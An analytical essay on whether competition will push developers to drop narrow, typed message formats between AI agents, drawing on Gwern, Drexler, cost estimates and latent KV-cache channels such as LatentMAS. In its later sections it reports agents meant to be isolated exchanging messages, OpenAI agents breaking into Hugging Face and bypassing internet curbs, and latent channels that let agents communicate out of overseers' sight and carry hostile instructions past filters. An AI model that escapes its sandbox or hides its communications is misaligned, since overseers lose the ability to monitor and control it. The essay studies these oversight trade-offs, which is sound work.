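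Bai and Shi, citing other research, note that safety, compliance or audit requirements prevent many deployed systems from changing which agents work together. They also note that the most influential frameworks, including AutoGen, still rely on handwritten prompts. Their own experiment found that revising the prompts could reverse the ranking of message formats, so a developer's experience with one format may reflect the prompts more than the format.

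## Whether a performance penalty would make developers drop narrow interfaces

The worry that competition will drive out narrow interfaces depends on three claims, and all of them have to hold:

1. Restricting messages makes a system less accurate, slower or more expensive than its best unrestricted rival.
2. Customers choose the system that performs better.
3. Developers who keep the restriction lose business until they drop it or close down.

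AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up by making an AI system behave as people intend, rather than building the most capable system without regard to that aim. When a developer restricts messages for safety, the competitiveness penalty is an alignment tax, though some of PACT's results suggest that it can be negative. In his 2019 talk *Current Work in AI Alignment*, Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax: reducing it and getting developers to accept it. Delayed formatting reduces the tax on a narrow interface, whereas a law requiring readable messages would get developers to accept it.

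### The case that restricted systems lose

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, is the classic statement of the argument. It compares two kinds of AI rather than two message formats. A tool AI only gives information to people, who then decide what to do, while an agent AI acts by itself. Keeping an AI as a tool restricts its interface with the world.

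Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step in a process limits the speed of the whole. If human checks take up a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, for example, faster machines can at most double its speed. As machines get faster, human checks take up a larger share of the total time.

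Gwern also argues that agents reason and learn better than tools because they can choose which data to examine, how long to think and what to look up. In some learning problems, a system needs on the order of 1/ε random examples to reach an error rate of ε, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it picks the examples itself. In Chu and Shen's repair-manual task, an agent that could ask a question had a similar advantage. A narrow interface that allows questions can keep much of this advantage.

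The essay includes a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act and so can do anything a tool can. The same reasoning applies to messages, since agents allowed to write anything can also write valid JSON. The best possible result with free-form messages is therefore at least as good as the best with typed ones.

But Gwern notes that the agent must first learn when acting doesn't help, and language models often fail to learn when writing more doesn't help. The free-prose teams in PACT's tests could have written equally short records, but they didn't, and they scored lower. The proof is about ideal agents, and developers have to choose among systems they can build.

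Under Amdahl's law, a system with a narrow interface may even be faster if someone has to check the messages. A program can check a typed message in milliseconds, but checking prose takes a person or another model.

Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and argues that the pressure to adopt them will remain even though regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop adoption.

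### The case that bounded services can compete

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single general agent. Many systems each do a limited task, and by definition they can together do anything a general agent could, including developing new services. Customers therefore lose no capability by using them, so the two approaches compete on how easily developers can build and run each.

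Drexler argues that developers already build systems from separate components because it is practical. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, has components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting the instructions. Developers can test each component alone, compare it with rival versions, reuse it in another product and use it to check other components.

He also argues that competition need not loosen restrictions. A system that does a bounded task as efficiently as possible spends no resources on anything else, so stronger optimization should make it more focused. He sees human guidance as more than a delay, since finding out what people want is part of providing a useful service. He thinks basic AI research needs little human intervention because its results don't act on the world directly. If he is right, people can guide a system without approving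 every step, and Amdahl's law matters less.

Drexler acknowledges the criticism that many specialized systems could be expensive to develop. He answers that developers start with components that already work and combine them, rather than dividing up a general system. He still thinks someone will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. Advanced AI services, he adds, would make it easier.

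Current commercial products support part of this account. Developers build systems from agents with limited roles, but they mostly let those agents write prose to each other. Dividing work into services therefore doesn't require narrow messages, although narrow messages make each service easier to test.

### A break-even price for lost solutions

PACT's run on SWE-agent gives a rough idea of how valuable a task must be before lost accuracy outweighs the tokens saved. Let *V* be the value of a solved task in dollars and *p* the price of a million input tokens. The unrestricted version solved 128 tasks with 314.6 million input tokens, so its net value was 128*V* − 314.6*p*. The restricted version's was 121*V* − 156.0*p*. The unrestricted version is therefore better if

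7*V* > 158.6*p*, or *V* > 22.7*p*.

The restriction saved about 22.7 million tokens for each solution it lost. At $1 per million tokens, those tokens would cost about $23, so free-form messages are the better choice if a solved task is worth more than that. Many software repairs are, since a programmer might spend hours on them.

The break-even point rises with the price of tokens and is about $113 at $5 per million. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for text it had already processed, and nearly all the saved tokens were for such text, the break-even point would fall to about $2.30.

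The estimate is also very uncertain, because the gap is only seven tasks in 500. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from 34 fewer solved tasks with the restriction to 20 more. With 34 fewer, the break-even point at $1 per million tokens would be $4.70. If the restriction raised the number of solved tasks, free-form messages would have no advantage at any value.

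Huang and colleagues found such a result with OpenHands, where the restricted version solved 18 more tasks and used about 24 million more tokens in total. Each additional solution took about 1.3 million tokens, or $1.30 at the same price, so the restricted version is better here for any task worth more than $1.30 to solve.

The calculation for SWE-agent also assumes that the developer does nothing with the savings. The restricted version failed 379 tasks. If second attempts used as many tokens as the first, retrying all of them would take less than 156.0 million tokens, and the restriction saved 158.6 million. Solving seven of them (1.8%) would close the gap. However, the developer would need a way to recognize failures, such as a good set of tests, and tasks that failed once may well fail again. The savings could instead help pay for a stronger model.

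The estimate omits the cost of output tokens, though the number of model calls hardly changed (21,398 without the restriction and 20,623 with it). It also omits the cost of enforcing the restriction, which can be substantial. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages.

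### Whether customers would switch

Customers probably wouldn't notice a performance penalty of 1.4 points, so they couldn't respond to it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, a customer would have to try about 15,000 tasks with each version. Trying both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but few customers would run even a much smaller test. They would, however, see the price on every bill, so they may prefer the restricted system when the savings are large.

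Large penalties are easier to notice. With GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an unprotected team's, and users would soon find out which jobs their assistant could no longer do. Some would accept this for protection against attacks, but others might not, especially if no attack had ever affected them.

Customers also care about more than the share of tasks solved. Reliability was the biggest difficulty for the developers in Pan and colleagues' survey. A bank may prefer a system that solves fewer cases but never pays the wrong person, because one such payment could cost more than the extra solved cases are worth. The value *V* in the break-even formula doesn't include the cost of failures, so the formula leaves out this reason for restricting messages.

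A developer can also restrict some messages and leave others free. An assistant might pass only dates and yes-or-no answers from its web reader to the agent that can spend money, while its other agents write freely. Competition would then push developers to drop individual restrictions, most likely those with the largest performance penalties. In the security tests, the largest penalties affected tasks that required an agent to act on outside instructions, which are also the tasks where a hostile message could do the most harm. Developers could therefore keep most of a system's typed fields but drop the ones that matter most for safety.

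### Agents that exchange internal states

So far, the unrestricted alternative has been ordinary prose. A latent channel goes further by passing a model's internal numerical states directly to another agent. People can't read these messages, but they could bring better answers, lower costs and much faster responses. That may become the strongest competitive reason to abandon narrow interfaces.

Zhou and colleagues give a theoretical reason for wanting such a channel. They describe writing as a function *f* that turns an internal state *h* into a message *f*(*h*). Many states can produce the same message, so the receiver can't recover the exact state. But the argument doesn't show that the lost information matters for the task. For example, a colleague who reads "parse_date() rejects two-digit years" doesn't need everything else in the sender's memory.

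Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced LatentMAS, which works without additional training. It uses the key-value (KV) cache, in which a model stores numbers it has calculated for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In a team with a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, the method works as follows:

1. The planner reads the question. Instead of writing words, it feeds the output of its last layer back in as its next input. A fixed matrix converts each output into a suitable input.
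2. After at most 80 such steps, a program copies the planner's KV cache into the critic, layer by layer.
3. The critic and the refiner each add their own steps and pass on the enlarged cache.
4. The solver reads the cache and writes the answer in ordinary text.

Zou and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how models represent meaning, one of these steps can hold as much information as hundreds of tokens of text (about 377 for Qwen3-8B). This is an upper limit, and the proof doesn't show that the model fills a step with useful information.

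On nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming, LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as teams that exchanged text, and it used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens. The widely quoted accuracy gain of 14.6% is relative to a single model. The reported average gains over text teams were 2.8% for the four-agent chain and 4.6% for a design in which specialists reported to a summarizer.

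Even these figures look high compared with the detailed results. Across the 24 comparisons with Qwen3 models for each design, accuracy rose by an average of about 1.5 percentage points for the chain and 0.8 for the specialists, which are relative gains of only about 2.3% and 1.3%. The speed advantage is much larger and more consistent than the accuracy gain.

It is also doubtful that the latent channel produced the gain in accuracy. Zou and colleagues tested two hybrids with Qwen3-8B, which separate the effect of how the agents reasoned from the effect of how they sent messages. The text team's scores come from the main experiment.

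| Reasoning | Messages | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Python functions (MBPP+) | Medical questions (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Text | Latent | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Latent | Text, last 128 tokens only | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Latent | Latent | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

When the agents reasoned in text, switching their messages from text to latent states lowered all three scores. Latent messages helped only when the agents also reasoned in latent states. Combining latent reasoning with text messages did worst, but those messages were cut to 128 tokens, so the result doesn't show how well latent reasoning would work with a complete message or a carefully designed record.

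That comparison matters because free prose is a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues modelled their free-prose team on Zou and colleagues' text team. With Qwen3-8B, PACT beat the free-prose team by 8.4 points on the pipeline tasks (69.5% against 61.1%), while LatentMAS beat its own text team by about 1.3 points on average across the nine benchmarks in the chain design. The two studies used different tasks and token limits, so these gains don't establish which method is more accurate. But they suggest that a good schema could match or exceed the accuracy of a latent channel, leaving speed as the channel's main advantage.

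### What latent channels require

Passing internal states requires direct access to the model's KV cache, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally give their customers. The agents in LatentMAS must also have layers of the same shape, though Zou and colleagues suggest a trained adapter for connecting different models. Cache-to-Cache, an earlier method described in *Beyond tokens* (2026), uses a trained component to blend the sender's cache with the receiver's.

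The messages are also large. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and at two bytes per number its cache takes about 147 kilobytes per token. A 1,000-token context produces a cache of about 147 megabytes, while the text itself takes a few kilobytes. Copying this much data within one data center is practical, but sending it between companies for every message would be expensive. Of the methods that *Beyond tokens* surveys, LatentMAS requires transferring the most data.

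Researchers are working on these limits. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats text and caches as alternatives that a system can choose between. Two papers from October 2026 keep the basic design of LatentMAS. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses a chain of four copies of the same model, and only the last one writes text. *SkillMem* adds a compact store of skills to a team whose earlier agents also communicate without text.

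The developers of the leading models can access their own models' internal states, so they could use latent channels inside their products without waiting for a common standard. Outsiders would see only the final answer and might not know that the agents had stopped communicating with each other in text.

Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a debug mode in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context that produced its latent message. In one example, the text shows the refiner misreading the price of a doll, which leads to the wrong final answer. When they checked 100 answers by hand, the debug text was correct for 77 of the 80 correct answers and contained an error for 18 of the 20 wrong ones.

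This makes the text useful for finding mistakes, but it isn't a translation of the message, because the model writes it separately. The text and the message could both go wrong just because the question is hard. A filter that checks the debug text would still let the cache through unchecked. Writing the text for every message would also use up much of the time the latent channel saves. For the security designs, a latent channel would remove the protection completely, since the cache could carry everything the reader had taken in from a hostile web page.

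### Commercial and legal reasons to keep restrictions

Debugging gives developers a reason to keep messages readable even if the system performs somewhat worse. When a team of agents books the wrong flight, someone has to find out which agent made the mistake. Typed records make this easier than prose because a program can search thousands of them for, say, every message with a missing date. The benefit is greatest while a system is new and fails often. If failures become rare, a developer may decide that faster messages matter more than easier debugging.

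Compatibility is a more durable reason. An airline's booking agent and a travel company's assistant may run on different models, and neither company is likely to give the other access to its model's internal states. The agents need a format that both can process, which favors text and typed fields over latent channels. But this argument applies mainly to links between companies, and compatibility doesn't require narrow messages, since A2A lets agents from different companies exchange ordinary prose.

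Liability could make developers keep better records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software and applies to new products from December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after an injured person sues, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company that can show exactly what each agent received has an advantage in such a case. But complete records can also prove that the company was at fault, so companies also have a reason not to keep detailed ones.

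The EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and to allow effective human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a new law has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act doesn't prescribe a message format, so a developer might meet the record-keeping duty by logging tool calls and decisions while the agents exchange prose or even latent states, although latent states would make human oversight harder to demonstrate.

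These pressures give developers more reason to keep messages readable and maintain good records than to limit what a message can contain. A log of free prose can help an investigator after an accident, but it doesn't prevent a hostile instruction from reaching an agent with access to a bank account. Developers need a direct reason to keep those limits, such as large losses from attacks or a customer that insists on them.

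### What laboratories did in 2026

Some recent decisions show that AI companies will accept limits that slow their work, at least for a time. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. After another incident in September, it paused training and other work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

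In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the mechanism Gwern describes, since Anthropic made its willingness to accept a limit depend on what its rivals were doing.

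Neither case is good evidence about how developers choose message formats. A few executives decided on OpenAI's pauses after serious incidents that attracted public attention, while thousands of developers choose message formats for their own products, usually without public attention. Anthropic changed a promise, so its decision doesn't show how much performance it would give up in a working product. A pause also delays a company's work for a limited time, whereas a narrow interface that lowers performance does so on every task for as long as the developer keeps it.
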